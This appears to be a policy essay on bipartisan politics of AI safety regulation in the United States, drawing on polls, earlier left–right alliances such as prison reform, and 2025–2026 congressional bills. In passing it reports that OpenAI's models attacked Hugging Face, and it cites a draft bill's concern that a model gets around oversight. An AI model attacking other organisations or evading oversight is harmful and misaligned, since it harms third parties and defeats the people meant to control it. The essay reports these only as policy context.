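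Simple arithmetic supports part of the argument that AI regulation favors large companies. In a hypothetical case where mandatory tests cost $5 million, they would add 0.5% to the costs of a company that spends $1 billion on a model, but 50% to those of a start-up that spends $10 million. A law could exempt cheaper models, so that the start-up would pay for tests only when it tried to catch up with the leaders. Companies' motives are weaker evidence for the argument, because although Anthropic may gain from regulation, other AI companies and investors gain from its absence and have spent heavily to prevent it.

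On free speech, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (2026) asked Congress to stop the government from coercing AI providers into changing content for partisan reasons, and to give Americans a way to seek redress if an agency tried. A narrow testing law could respect this principle, because checking whether a model helps design a virus does not require judging its opinions. AFPI's agenda is harder to reconcile with it, since it recommends evaluating models for "woke ideology". Someone would have to decide which answers are biased, even though the testing itself is not coercion.

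Supporters of limited government add that future administrations would inherit any power the government is given. If Trump's officials could refuse to approve a model, the next Democratic president's officials could too. For conservatives who remember arguments over social media moderation, this is probably the best reason to define the government's power narrowly, and perhaps not to grant it at all.

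### Racing China or slowing down

The argument that the United States must beat China and the argument that humans must stay in control of AI conflict most directly over whether to slow down. Nicastro (2026), in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, identifies beating China as the White House's "master rationale" for rejecting limits. An agreement that slows both countries is the obvious way around this objection. Trump said in May that he and Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", so a Republican president could conceivably consider one.

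It is less popular with his voters. In a Fox News (2026) poll that month, about six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently on AI, while about six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate with other countries. The signatories of the May letter avoided the problem by saying that America should lead the world in AI innovation and asking for tests before release, which a country can require while still competing to lead.

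A less noticed conflict concerns open models, which anyone can download and run. AFPI promotes them so that small companies can compete with large ones, and Toscano and colleagues favour open-source software because it makes families and towns less dependent on distant companies. But nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so the government could do little if it turned out to help terrorists make a biological weapon, a danger AFPI takes seriously. Mandatory approval would have to restrict at least some of the open models that other conservatives want.

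### Polls of Republicans and Democrats

Republican voters are much closer to Democrats than Republican officials are. The table draws on an AI Policy Institute poll in the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, a Vanderbilt University poll in Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026), and a survey in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. It also uses figures that Common Dreams took from a poll for Demand Progress, a progressive group, and a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Quotation marks show the pollsters' exact words.

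| View | Republicans | Democrats | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Support a "formal review process for the most advanced AI models" before their general release | 64% | 76% | Star-Telegram |
| Favour regulating AI | 61% | 56% | Axios |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | 53% | 60% | Cobb County Courier |
| "large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy" | 74% | 81% | Common Dreams |
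| Trust companies to "adequately prioritize safety" | 18% | 8% | Common Dreams |
| Somewhat or very worried about losing work to AI (employed people only) | 32% | 50% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

The first question is the closest to what the May letter demanded, and nearly two thirds of Republicans agreed. But "formal review" sounds reasonable and leaves unclear whether the government could block a release, and the quoted wording doesn't mention any cost, delay or advantage for China. The pollster also exists to promote the "urgent need for public oversight of AI", according to the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026). Vanderbilt's result is therefore useful support from a university, though "regulating AI" could mean many different things.

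Job losses show the widest gap in the table, which is a little surprising given how often populists talk about them. Distrust of large technology companies seems a better starting point with Republican voters.

The answers may also depend on who is in power. In a March 2025 survey, soon after Trump returned to office, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively (Pew Research Center, 2025). Some Republicans who would accept a review by Trump's administration might well object to the same review under a Democrat.

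Polls have also found opposition to preemption. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) reported "overwhelming bipartisan opposition" in three surveys during 2025, with headline margins ranging from 9 to 1 for safeguards to 3 to 1 against putting preemption in a defence bill. The institute campaigns against preemption, and the gap between the margins suggests that the results depend heavily on the question asked, though even the smaller margin is large.

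### From agreement to action

Voters can support AI safeguards without basing their vote on them. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found that 60% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI but that few considered it a top issue. Only 23% trusted Democrats more to handle it and 25% trusted Republicans more, so neither party had much of an advantage. A Republican senator who ignores the 64% who favour a review process may lose very few votes.

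Data centres are an exception, because people can see them. Annenberg found that 49% of Americans opposed new ones in their area and 21% supported them. Humans First has used this opposition to recruit, but its page on data centres lists seven risks of AI and puts existential risk last. People who join to protect their local water supply may not support a campaign to test advanced models.

Officials are harder to persuade than voters. When the May letter arrived, most people in the White House believed that America would win the AI race with light regulation, Axios reported, and even officials who supported testing had backed away from requiring approval. The letter did not quickly change Trump's mind. On 21 May, six days after the signatories wrote to him, he abandoned plans to sign an order that would have introduced only voluntary controls on powerful models. NDTV reported suspicions that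 his allies in Silicon Valley were responsible.

By October the administration had moved a long way towards what the signatories wanted. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner 2026) describes its unpublished framework as a "de facto" licensing system for models, though it was unclear which models it covered. The letter deserves little of the credit, because officials probably responded more to what the models could do than to how anyone worded the arguments. Between the letter and October, OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face and the heads of two leading AI companies had called for slower development. Platformer had already reported that a powerful new model was making officials reconsider their contempt for AI safety.

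### Moral framing and the choice of speaker

Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer ran the best-known experiments on choice of words. In *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013), they gave some people a message about harm to nature and others a message about pollution and contamination, which appealed to purity, a value that matters more to conservatives. The purity message largely removed the difference between liberals' and conservatives' attitudes to the environment.

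*From Gulf to Bridge* (2015) reported six studies on subjects including health care, military spending and same-sex marriage. People who tried to persuade the other side usually appealed to their own values, but arguments based on the audience's values typically worked better. For example, conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples were patriotic Americans than after reading an argument about fairness.

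Conservative texts on AI already use this kind of language. AFPI and Toscano and colleagues write about human dignity, and the May letter appeals to national loyalty. The experiments give good reason to think such language helps, but they tested it on other issues and measured opinions soon after people read a single message. Outside an experiment, a Republican who hears that AI threatens human dignity will also hear the president say that caution helps China.

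Most Republicans already agree with the basic case for safeguards. Using a better message to raise support for a review process from 64% to 70% would probably matter less than persuading one Republican in 20 to choose a candidate because of the issue. In July 2026 Public First Action, part of a network funded mainly by Anthropic, announced a $15 million project to build support for safeguards among conservatives (Baeza Garcia 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Its donors should care more about whether the project changes how people vote than whether it raises support for safeguards.

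The speaker could matter as much as the message. AE Studio's staff thought Republicans listened to them because they presented themselves as fellow conservatives. Political campaigners often rely on a trusted member of a group to vouch that a position is compatible with the group's beliefs. Zhang's experiment on *Nature*'s endorsement of Biden is stronger evidence than AE Studio's meetings that people judge information by its source. However, it shows that the wrong speaker can put people off, which doesn't quite establish that the right one can persuade them.

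The May letter suggests that having the right speaker is not enough either. Kremer told Transformer, "I know the president can be moved on issues," and few people have better credentials with Trump's supporters than she and Bannon. Trump still dropped an order much weaker than the one they wanted. A trusted speaker may get officials to hear an argument they would otherwise dismiss, but then lose to donors or advisers the officials trust just as much.

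An experiment could separate the effect of the messenger from the effect of the language by giving Republicans the same case for testing AI models from either a pastor or an AI researcher, in terms of either human dignity or harm. Half of each group would also read the claim that testing would help China. The researchers could then ask everyone to write to their senator, and check a month later who still supported testing.

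## What earlier alliances of left and right show

Nobody has run that experiment on AI, but earlier causes are a rougher test of how much a trusted speaker can do. Some conservatives have campaigned to reduce imprisonment, prepare for biological attacks and act on climate change, often with money from foundations that most conservatives would not trust. The results ranged from a major federal law to the end of several careers. Each attempt relied on people who vouched for the cause to their own side, which already trusted them.

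### Bipartisan compromises and transpartisan alliances

In a bipartisan compromise, leaders near the centre of each party bargain over a text until both sides can accept it, usually with advice from experts who present themselves as neutral. In a transpartisan alliance, committed people on the left and right want the same policy for different reasons. New America's *Tough on Criminal Justice Reform* quotes the researcher David Dagan, who described such an alliance as "true believers on each side reaching similar conclusions".

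Compromise between the parties has become harder. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Philanthropy in a Time of Polarization* argues that from the 1960s to the 1990s members of Congress could easily find allies in the other party, and foundations could fund research that both parties would use. Conservative Southern Democrats then lost their seats or became Republicans, and each party grew more uniform. Politicians used to look for approval from respected centrists, but now they need it from people their party's activists trust.

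### Conservatives persuading conservatives about prison

Prison reform is the best-known transpartisan alliance. In 1992 George H.W. Bush and Bill Clinton competed to seem tougher on crime, and Clinton flew home to Arkansas for the execution of a mentally disabled murderer. By 2015 several Republican presidential candidates wanted fewer people in prison. In *How Conservatives Turned Against Mass Incarceration*, Dagan and Teles (2015) trace much of the change to a few conservatives, above all Charles Colson.

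Charles Colson, an aide to Richard Nixon, spent seven months in prison after Watergate and became an evangelical Christian. In 1976 he founded the ministry Prison Fellowship. He argued that Christians who believed in redemption could not treat criminals as beyond help. For years most conservatives thought this view eccentric, but he opposed abortion and gay rights as firmly as they did, so they could not dismiss him as a liberal. His ministry also brought thousands of ordinary churchgoers into contact with prisoners.

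Pat Nolan did much of the recruiting. As Republican leader in the California Assembly, he had championed prison building, and then he served 25 months in prison after an FBI sting. He later ran Prison Fellowship's policy work and approached friends he had made over decades in conservative politics. David Keene, a former chairman of the American Conservative Union, already agreed with him, but the anti-tax campaigner Grover Norquist at first did not. In 1993 Norquist had urged conservatives to campaign on crime now that the Cold War was over. He changed his mind because people he respected kept raising the subject: "When Dave Keene would say, 'What about this?' I'm willing to listen." By 2010 Newt Gingrich had joined them, and credited Colson and Nolan.

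These men lent the cause their reputations, though none was an expert on sentencing, and each one who joined made the next easier to recruit. They began with measures that few conservatives would want to oppose, such as a law against rape in prison. The Second Chance Act of 2008, which funded help for released prisoners, followed. George Soros's foundation, the Open Society Institute, managed a coalition of left and right behind that bill, but the coalition never campaigned under a name of its own.

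### Texas in 2007

Republicans won control of the Texas House in 2003, which gave them control of the whole state government. Activists around the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Texas saw an opportunity, because Democrats still feared looking soft on crime, while Republicans no longer needed the issue to win elections and now had to pay for the prisons.

Jerry Madden, a Republican, took over the Texas House corrections committee in 2005. He was new to the subject and said the Republican Speaker had told him not to build any more prisons. He worked with John Whitmire, a Democratic state senator who had helped direct the state's prison construction in the 1990s. Governor Rick Perry vetoed their first plan, which would have shortened probation, after prosecutors objected.

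Madden (2009) told Congress that an official projection in 2007 showed Texas would have 17,000 more prisoners within five years. According to the Council of State Governments Justice Center (2009), the legislature rejected plans to spend $523 million on building and running more prisons. It put $241 million into drug treatment, mental health care and short-term centres for people who would otherwise have gone back to prison for breaking the terms of their release. This time Perry agreed. The state had a budget surplus, so it could have afforded the prisons.

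Pew Charitable Trusts' *Changing Direction* (2008) forecast that the plan would save Texas $210 million over two years, and another $233 million if fewer people reoffended and the state could avoid building three prisons. Pew, a large centrist foundation, was helping to pay for the work behind the plan. Two years later, some of the treatment beds had still not opened. But Texas closed a prison in 2011 and several more afterwards, which few people would have predicted in the 1990s.

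Other conservative states paid attention because the example came from Texas. Madden and Marc Levin of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, both toured legislatures from South Carolina to North Dakota. In 2010 the foundation launched a campaign called Right on Crime, and Nolan recruited its famous signatories, including Gingrich and Norquist. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which had promoted "three strikes" sentencing laws to conservative legislators in the 1990s, began distributing model bills based on Pew's recommendations.

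### Who paid for the conservative campaign

Pew funded Levin's and Nolan's advocacy and many of Madden's trips, often to states where its own experts were giving free advice. The openly liberal Public Welfare Foundation gave grants to the Texas Public Policy Foundation and to Nolan's group. Seema Gajwani, who ran the Public Welfare Foundation's criminal justice programme, said of the conservatives, "They use different words, which is what we want them to do." Dagan said left and right kept their cooperation "very discreet to avoid tainting the credibility of the activists".

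Jordan Schachtel's complaint about Humans First would apply to much of this, since liberal donors were paying conservatives to make a case that liberals could not make themselves. But Colson had been making that case for decades before Pew got involved, and Levin's job began with a gift from Tim Dunn, a Texas oilman who had heard Colson on the radio. Right on Crime could probably have kept making the case on a smaller scale if Pew had stopped funding it. It is harder to say that Humans First could do the same without its donors, given how it began.

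The donors also left the arguments to the conservatives, and the left got less than it wanted. Even a transpartisan alliance involves some compromise when it has to write legislation. The Open Society Institute had first proposed moving money from prisons to schools, clinics and parks in the neighbourhoods that lost the most people to prison. Under Pew, most of the money went to probation, treatment and other parts of the justice system. In 2013, a group that included leaders of the ACLU complained that the cuts in imprisonment were too small.

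Persuasion was only part of the reason the reformers succeeded. Crime had been falling since the early 1990s, and after September 2001 voters worried more about terrorism, so reformers were no longer asking Republicans to give up an issue that won elections. Many police and prosecutors still objected, but Dagan and Teles point out that these groups mattered less to the party than the oil industry or the anti-abortion movement.

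### The First Step Act and the retreat

Congress moved more slowly than the states. In August 2016, Washington Monthly's *How Do You Get Ideologues to Change Their Minds* said a federal sentencing bill might pass that year, but the bill did not pass. National Affairs' *Conservatives and Criminal Justice*, a later version of Dagan and Teles's history, warned that rising crime or Donald Trump's "authoritarian populism" could reverse the conservatives' progress.

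The warning about Trump looked wrong at first. In December 2018 he signed the First Step Act, which shortened some mandatory drug sentences, let people sentenced under older, harsher crack cocaine rules ask for a reduction, and allowed many prisoners to move out of prison earlier by completing programmes. His son-in-law, Jared Kushner, had pushed for it inside the White House. Kushner's father had been in federal prison, so once again personal experience of prison helped produce a conservative reformer. The Senate passed the act by 87 votes to 12, with 38 Republicans in favour and 12 against. The law covered only federal prisons, which held about one in eight of the country's prisoners.

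The warning about crime was more accurate. Murders rose by nearly 30% in 2020, and Republicans resumed attacking Democrats over crime. Ron DeSantis had voted for an early version of the First Step Act as a congressman, but in 2023 he called it a "jailbreak bill" and promised to repeal it. Louisiana, which had reduced sentences in 2017, abolished parole for most new crimes in 2024. The retreat extended beyond Republicans, as about two thirds of California's voters approved tougher penalties for some theft and drug offences that autumn.

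The federal law survived even as enthusiasm for it faded. In June 2025 Trump's own Bureau of Prisons told its staff to make fuller use of it to send people home early. This is consistent with the research on repeals. Persuading Republicans made it possible to pass the law, but it did not stop them from changing their minds when crime became a useful election issue again.

### The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense

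The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense fits the older model of retired leaders and expert advice. It began in 2014 as the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, led by Joe Lieberman, the Democratic nominee for vice president in 2000, and Tom Ridge, a Republican and the first secretary of homeland security. The panel's *A National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2015) lists four other members: the Democrats Tom Daschle and Donna Shalala, and the Republicans James Greenwood and Kenneth Wainstein. All six had held high office and could expect their own party to listen to them.

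The conservative Hudson Institute was one of its hosts, and universities, foundations and industry funded it, according to the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *A National Blueprint for Biodefense* (2015). Open Philanthropy was among the donors, but its grants for AI policy have caused far more trouble. This suggests that conservatives mind Open Philanthropy's money less when they already trust the recipients and the subject does not divide them.

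The 2015 report made 33 recommendations, divided into 87 actions, and proposed that the vice president take charge of biodefense. The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense (2019) later listed its successes, including full funding for a network of animal health laboratories and a meeting with Vice President Joe Biden less than two months after the report came out.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's own audit, *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021), is much less flattering. In five years the government had completed three of the 87 actions. It had taken some action on 56 and none on 22, and had dealt with the other six only through emergency measures against COVID-19. The most important success was a National Biodefense Strategy, which the White House issued in 2018. But Trump put the health department in charge of it, and the commission thought that one department could not give orders to the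 rest. The commission may have marked the government harshly because it wanted more action, but it also had good reason to advertise its influence, so the low score is believable.

Low public attention probably explains both the agreement and the lack of results. In a survey cited in the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Biodefense Indicators*, nearly 80% did worry about natural outbreaks, and almost nine in ten thought terrorists might use biological weapons. But few people voted on the subject, so politicians in both parties could endorse the report and then ignore it without losing many votes. Ridge told a Senate committee in 2015 that four commissions had studied the problem since 2001 without much changing, according to CIDRAP's *Panel report recommends blueprint for fixing biodefense gaps* (2015).

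The White House has shown the same neglect under both parties. Barack Obama's staff abolished a senior biodefense post after the 2009 flu pandemic faded, then had to appoint a coordinator when Ebola reached the United States. Obama later set up a permanent office, Trump closed it, and Biden reopened it. When COVID-19 finally drew wide attention to the subject, Americans divided by party over masks and vaccines.

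The commission has continued its work, and its 2024 report recommended 36 steps, according to the Atlantic Council's *About the Commission*. It may have been more useful as a pool of future officials than as a source of laws. Wainstein went on to run intelligence at Biden's Department of Homeland Security, and Gerald Parker, one of the commission's expert advisers, led biosecurity work in Trump's White House for part of 2025.

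### How climate policy lost its Republicans

Environmental policy used to have plenty of Republican support. Bean and Teles note in *God and Climate* that the major environmental laws of the 1970s and the 1990 revision of the Clean Air Act depended on it. When environmental groups prepared for a climate bill in the late 2000s, they tried both a centrist compromise and an alliance with evangelical Christians.

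The compromise came from the U.S. Climate Action Partnership, whose members included large companies and environmental groups. It had 32 members by the end of 2008, according to Bartosiewicz and Miley. The partnership settled on cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. Economists had designed cap and trade to use market forces, and the Republican senator John McCain had repeatedly sponsored bills based on it.

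The House passed a cap and trade bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) describes how protesters from the new Tea Party movement confronted members of Congress at public meetings that summer, and how McCain and other Republicans "melted away". In July 2010 the Democrats gave up, because no version could get near 60 votes in the Senate.

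Skocpol blames the cap-and-trade bill's defeat on insider bargaining with too few voters behind it. Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* rejects that criticism of the partnership. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* adds that the bill would have passed without the filibuster, or if the recession had come at another time, and everyone would be praising the strategy. That is a fair warning against learning too much from one defeat, but it doesn't explain why Republicans turned against the whole subject afterwards, as Skocpol's account of pressure from the party's own activists does.

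The alliance with evangelicals had failed by then. In February 2006 the Evangelical Environmental Network published a call for action on climate change, signed by well-known pastors such as Rick Warren. The Hewlett Foundation and the Energy Foundation paid for the campaign. *Spreading the Gospel of Climate Change* (Bean and Teles 2015) describes how quickly other evangelicals defeated it. James Dobson, whose radio programme reached millions, attacked Richard Cizik, the chief lobbyist of the National Association of Evangelicals and the campaign's best-known champion. Colson sided with Dobson. He had done the most to make prison reform respectable among conservatives, but he helped make climate action unacceptable to them.

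None of the prominent pastors who had signed criticised Dobson publicly. Few had meant to do more than sign, and an editor at *Christianity Today* called himself "just part of the shimmering penumbra of signatures". Bean and Teles conclude that the campaign could bring leaders together but had no body of supporters willing to fight for it. At one Florida megachurch whose senior pastor had signed, the assistant pastor who ran its environmental work avoided mentioning climate change for fear of putting members off. Years later, "Report Concedes Failure in Green Smuggling Effort to Co-opt Evangelicals" in *The American Spectator* still used the outside backing to attack the cause.

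Cizik lost his job in December 2008 after saying in an interview that he was open to civil unions for gay couples. Colson could defend prisoners because he agreed with other evangelicals about nearly everything else. Cizik had already lost much of their trust by disagreeing with them about climate, and they would not tolerate a second disagreement.

Some elected Republicans suffered too. Bob Inglis, a South Carolina congressman who accepted climate science and had proposed a carbon tax, lost his 2010 primary by more than two to one, although his vote for the 2008 bank bailout also hurt him. Mike Castle of Delaware, one of the eight who voted for cap and trade, lost a Senate primary to a Tea Party candidate that September. But the five of the eight who ran for the House again in 2010 all won. Mark Kirk of Illinois, another of the eight, disowned his vote and became a senator. Lindsey Graham,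 who had been working on a Senate bill with the Democrat John Kerry, said he no longer found the science convincing, and kept his seat. Voters did not often punish Republicans for supporting action on climate change, but a few defeats were enough to frighten the others, and Kirk and Graham had shown that they could change their positions and stay in office.

### The cases that nobody remembers

The evangelical climate campaign had respected pastors and a moral argument, but unlike prison reform, it had little time, few committed followers and much stronger opponents. Together, the two cases suggest that an alliance needs more than the respected conservatives, patient donors and moral arguments that prison reform had.

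*Can Transpartisan Coalitions Overcome Polarization?* (Hurlburt and Polimedio, 2016) compared four alliances of left and right and reviewed several others. Only prison reform had brought broad change, and most of the efforts fell short of their promise. An alliance of progressives and Tea Party Republicans helped to hold down Pentagon spending from 2011 but lost ground once the terrorist group ISIS became a major issue, as Reason's *The Left/Right Alliance That Cut Pentagon Spending* also describes. Opponents of the Common Core school standards on both sides persuaded seven state legislatures to overturn or suspend them. But the opponents had not agreed on an alternative, and 42 states were still using the standards in 2016.

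| Cause | Who vouched | Who paid | What passed | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison reform | Colson, Nolan and Norquist; the ACLU on the left | Conservative donors, Pew, liberal foundations | Texas's 2007 package, the First Step Act and many state laws | The federal law; some states reversed course |
| Biodefense | Ridge and Lieberman | Universities, foundations, industry | A national strategy; 3 of 87 actions completed | The commission, but not the White House posts |
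| Cap and trade | McCain, for a time; environmental groups | Companies and environmental groups | A House bill | No federal limit on emissions |
| Evangelical climate campaign | Cizik and Warren | Hewlett and Energy foundations | Nothing | A small movement |
| Pentagon spending | Norquist; progressives such as Barney Frank | Donors, on a smaller scale than for prisons | Spending limits | About four years of cuts |

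Even one clear success in this table probably overstates how often such alliances succeed, because researchers write case studies only of alliances that got far enough to leave a record. The table also can't show that vouching caused the successes, because nearly every failure had it too. Vouching seems necessary for getting a new idea past a party's activists, but plainly not sufficient.

### What is different about AI

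Dagan and Teles doubted that others could copy the prison reform alliance on issues that require more regulation, taxes or spending. Colson and Norquist were asking conservatives to apply their usual distrust of government to prisons. Mandatory tests for AI models would require conservatives to give the government a new power, so in that respect AI safety looks more like climate policy than prison reform. The 2025 campaign against a ban on state AI laws was easier, since left and right only had to stop a bill.

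On industry opposition, AI is also closer to climate than to prison reform. Prison reformers faced prosecutors and police unions, but no opponent who could spend as much on politics as the AI industry can. AI differs from oil, though, because some of the industry's money comes from Anthropic and supports safeguards, and because many populist Republicans already dislike the technology companies. Hurlburt and Polimedio found that transpartisan alliances do better when a party is internally divided, as the Republicans clearly are on AI.

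Time may be the largest difference. Colson founded his ministry 31 years before the Texas vote and 42 years before the First Step Act. A conservative who started worrying about AI in 2023 can't build a record like that before the decisions that matter most. AI groups can recruit people conservatives already trust, but the evangelical climate campaign did that too, and those people abandoned it under pressure. AI also changes faster than prisons, which worked much the same way in 2007 as in 1997. An AI law may need revising every year or two as models improve, so its supporters would have to hold their alliance together through several votes.

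Prison reform advanced while voters were focused on other issues, and biodefense never decided an election. AI is already an election issue, which usually makes cooperation between parties harder. But politicians competed to be harsh on crime in the 1990s because voters rewarded it, and on AI most voters in both parties say they want safeguards. Public attention could therefore push Republicans towards a deal, provided the issue does not become identified with one politician. The Common Core's supporters let people identify it with Obama, and conservatives were soon calling it "Obamacore". A Democratic presidential candidate who made AI safety a personal cause in 2028 could turn conservatives against it in the same way, and a law closely associated with Trump could have trouble keeping Democratic support.

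## What support from both parties has achieved

The short record of AI policy begins with a case in which the AI safety field acted without Republican support. Some advocates who lobbied Congress between 2022 and 2024 think the field made a serious mistake by relying on Biden's executive order of October 2023. They would have endorsed only measures with sponsors from both parties, which an executive order doesn't have. They also doubt that the order would have prevented much, because it did not stop companies from releasing a model that had done badly in safety tests. Stronger rules would have required a law, and by then many Republicans associated the subject with Biden. The party promised in its 2024 platform to cancel the order.

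Defenders of the order answer that Congress was not going to act anyway, and events in 2024 partly support them. Two Democratic and two Republican senators sponsored a bill to establish the AI Safety Institute in law, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it. The House Science Committee approved a similar bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Neither bill became law. The critics are probably right that the order made Republicans warier, but the damage seems to have been limited. In May 2025, Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and colleagues from both parties introduced a bill to protect employees of AI companies who report dangers.

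Advocates tend to claim bipartisan success at any stage from access to durable law, although access is common and durable law is very rare. Access means that officials from both parties will listen, as they do when they host Horizon fellows. The next stage is for members of both parties to sponsor a bill. The bill still needs enough votes to pass, and the law then has to survive the next change of power.

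### The vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already objected to the ban. In June, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop it because it took away the states' authority. Child-safety groups wanted to keep state laws on chatbots and faked sexual images, and musicians in Tennessee wanted to keep their state's law against AI imitations of their voices.

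Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had the most influence at the end. On 29 June she and Ted Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws that protect children and artists. Child-safety campaigners and populists such as Steve Bannon thought the deal was far too weak, and she withdrew from it the next day. She then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the ban altogether. The Senate agreed early on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

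The fight had been closer than the final vote. Removing the ban took a simple majority, so the 47 Democrats needed four Republicans. Once Blackburn had abandoned the compromise, the Democrats evidently had those four votes, and everyone else had nothing to lose by joining the winning side.

AI safety groups belonged to what Leicht calls an "almost impossibly broad" alliance against the ban. They lobbied and helped hold the alliance together, but the Republicans who decided the matter talked about children, artists and states' rights, and hardly mentioned losing control of AI. The governors and Blackburn would probably still have objected if the safety groups had stayed out, but the safety groups would almost certainly have lost without the governors, the child-safety groups and the populists.

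Three months after the vote, California enacted a safety law for the largest AI developers. The House's ban would have made that law unenforceable. In December 2025 Congress also left preemption of state AI laws out of the annual defence bill.

### Chip exports to China

Limits on China's access to advanced chips have had more dependable support from both parties than anything else the AI safety field wants. Democrat Elizabeth Warren joined Republican Jim Banks in sponsoring the GAIN AI Act, and the Senate included it in the defence bill it passed in October 2025 by 77 votes to 20. The vote was on the whole defence bill, so it is weak evidence of how many senators would have supported the chip rule by itself. Nvidia lobbied against the chip rule, the White House opposed it, and negotiators left it out of the final bill in December.

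Trump announced the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China at about the same time. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had just proposed blocking such sales for 30 months. These senators had strong credibility on national security, and no one could plausibly dismiss Banks as a front for the left, but they still could not get their rule past a president who had sided with Nvidia.

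### The Trahan–Obernolte draft

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined two more members from each party in publishing a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would require advanced-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage to property. Developers would also have to cover models they use only internally, including the danger that a model gets around oversight.

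Breaking the safety rules could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. A full year at that rate would equal 73% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but less than 1% for one that takes in $50 billion.

In return, the draft would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but states could still regulate how people use the models. Trahan's office said the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could enforce the new standards.

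AI safety groups immediately rejected the draft bill, which three Democrats and three Republicans had put forward. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the states' minimum standards into a national maximum. His group had begun advertising against a ban on state AI laws in Massachusetts before the draft came out. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a former Tea Party organiser, praised the draft's attention to loss of control but also opposed preemption.

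Leicht, who liked the draft, thinks the safety groups gave up a lot by doing this. The draft would have made versions of the most ambitious state laws enforceable nationwide and strengthened the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In his account, the groups expected better terms later and were also tied to their allies from 2025, the unions, child-safety groups and populists who would never give up state laws in exchange for rules about catastrophic risk. He concedes that the bill was unlikely to pass anyway. He worries most that other politicians will see what happened to Trahan and decide not to attempt a compromise.

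Three years is a long time in AI, so someone who expects the worst dangers soon should want federal rules quickly, but should also worry about a period in which states cannot add to them. The alliance that won the 2025 vote was well suited to blocking a bad deal, but it also made a fairly good one much harder to accept.

### The stalled Senate talks

The Senate version of the bargain would also override state AI laws. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, has been negotiating it with Republicans including John Thune, the majority leader, and Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee. Their draft goes further than the House one, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would let the government block unsafe models and give AI companies a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

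Bipartisan Senate talks on an AI safety bill went from promising to stalled in under three weeks. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, the negotiators were arguing about how far it should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By 29 September, the talks had stalled. Cruz said, "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," and added that his committee could not take it up until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

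Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch", and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of the three. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted that Trump still opposed regulation. The only AI measure with a plausible chance before the election dealt with electricity costs, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it relatively toothless.

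The Senate text was still a draft on 18 November, when ethanelasky (2026) listed the main federal proposals in *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, a list that did not include the Trahan–Obernolte draft. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January will lapse, and a Democrat will then take over Cruz's committee. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard, and ethanelasky also thinks a bipartisan safety bill is possible.

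Such a bill might still disappoint the people who have campaigned for it. ethanelasky, who had spoken with people involved in the drafting, described proposals for government-licensed organisations to evaluate AI models. Some versions would admit only for-profit companies, or exclude anyone who takes money from funders with ties to AI developers. Because Dustin Moskovitz has a stake in Anthropic, that exclusion might rule out every group that Coefficient Giving supports. This account is second-hand and the wording may change, but it suggests that suspicion of the field's donors could affect who tests AI models even after both parties have agreed to require testing.

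### Two networks, each with two parties

The dispute over these bills continued in the midterms, where each side spent money supporting candidates in both parties. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules. It has a Democratic committee, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Leading the Future $25 million.

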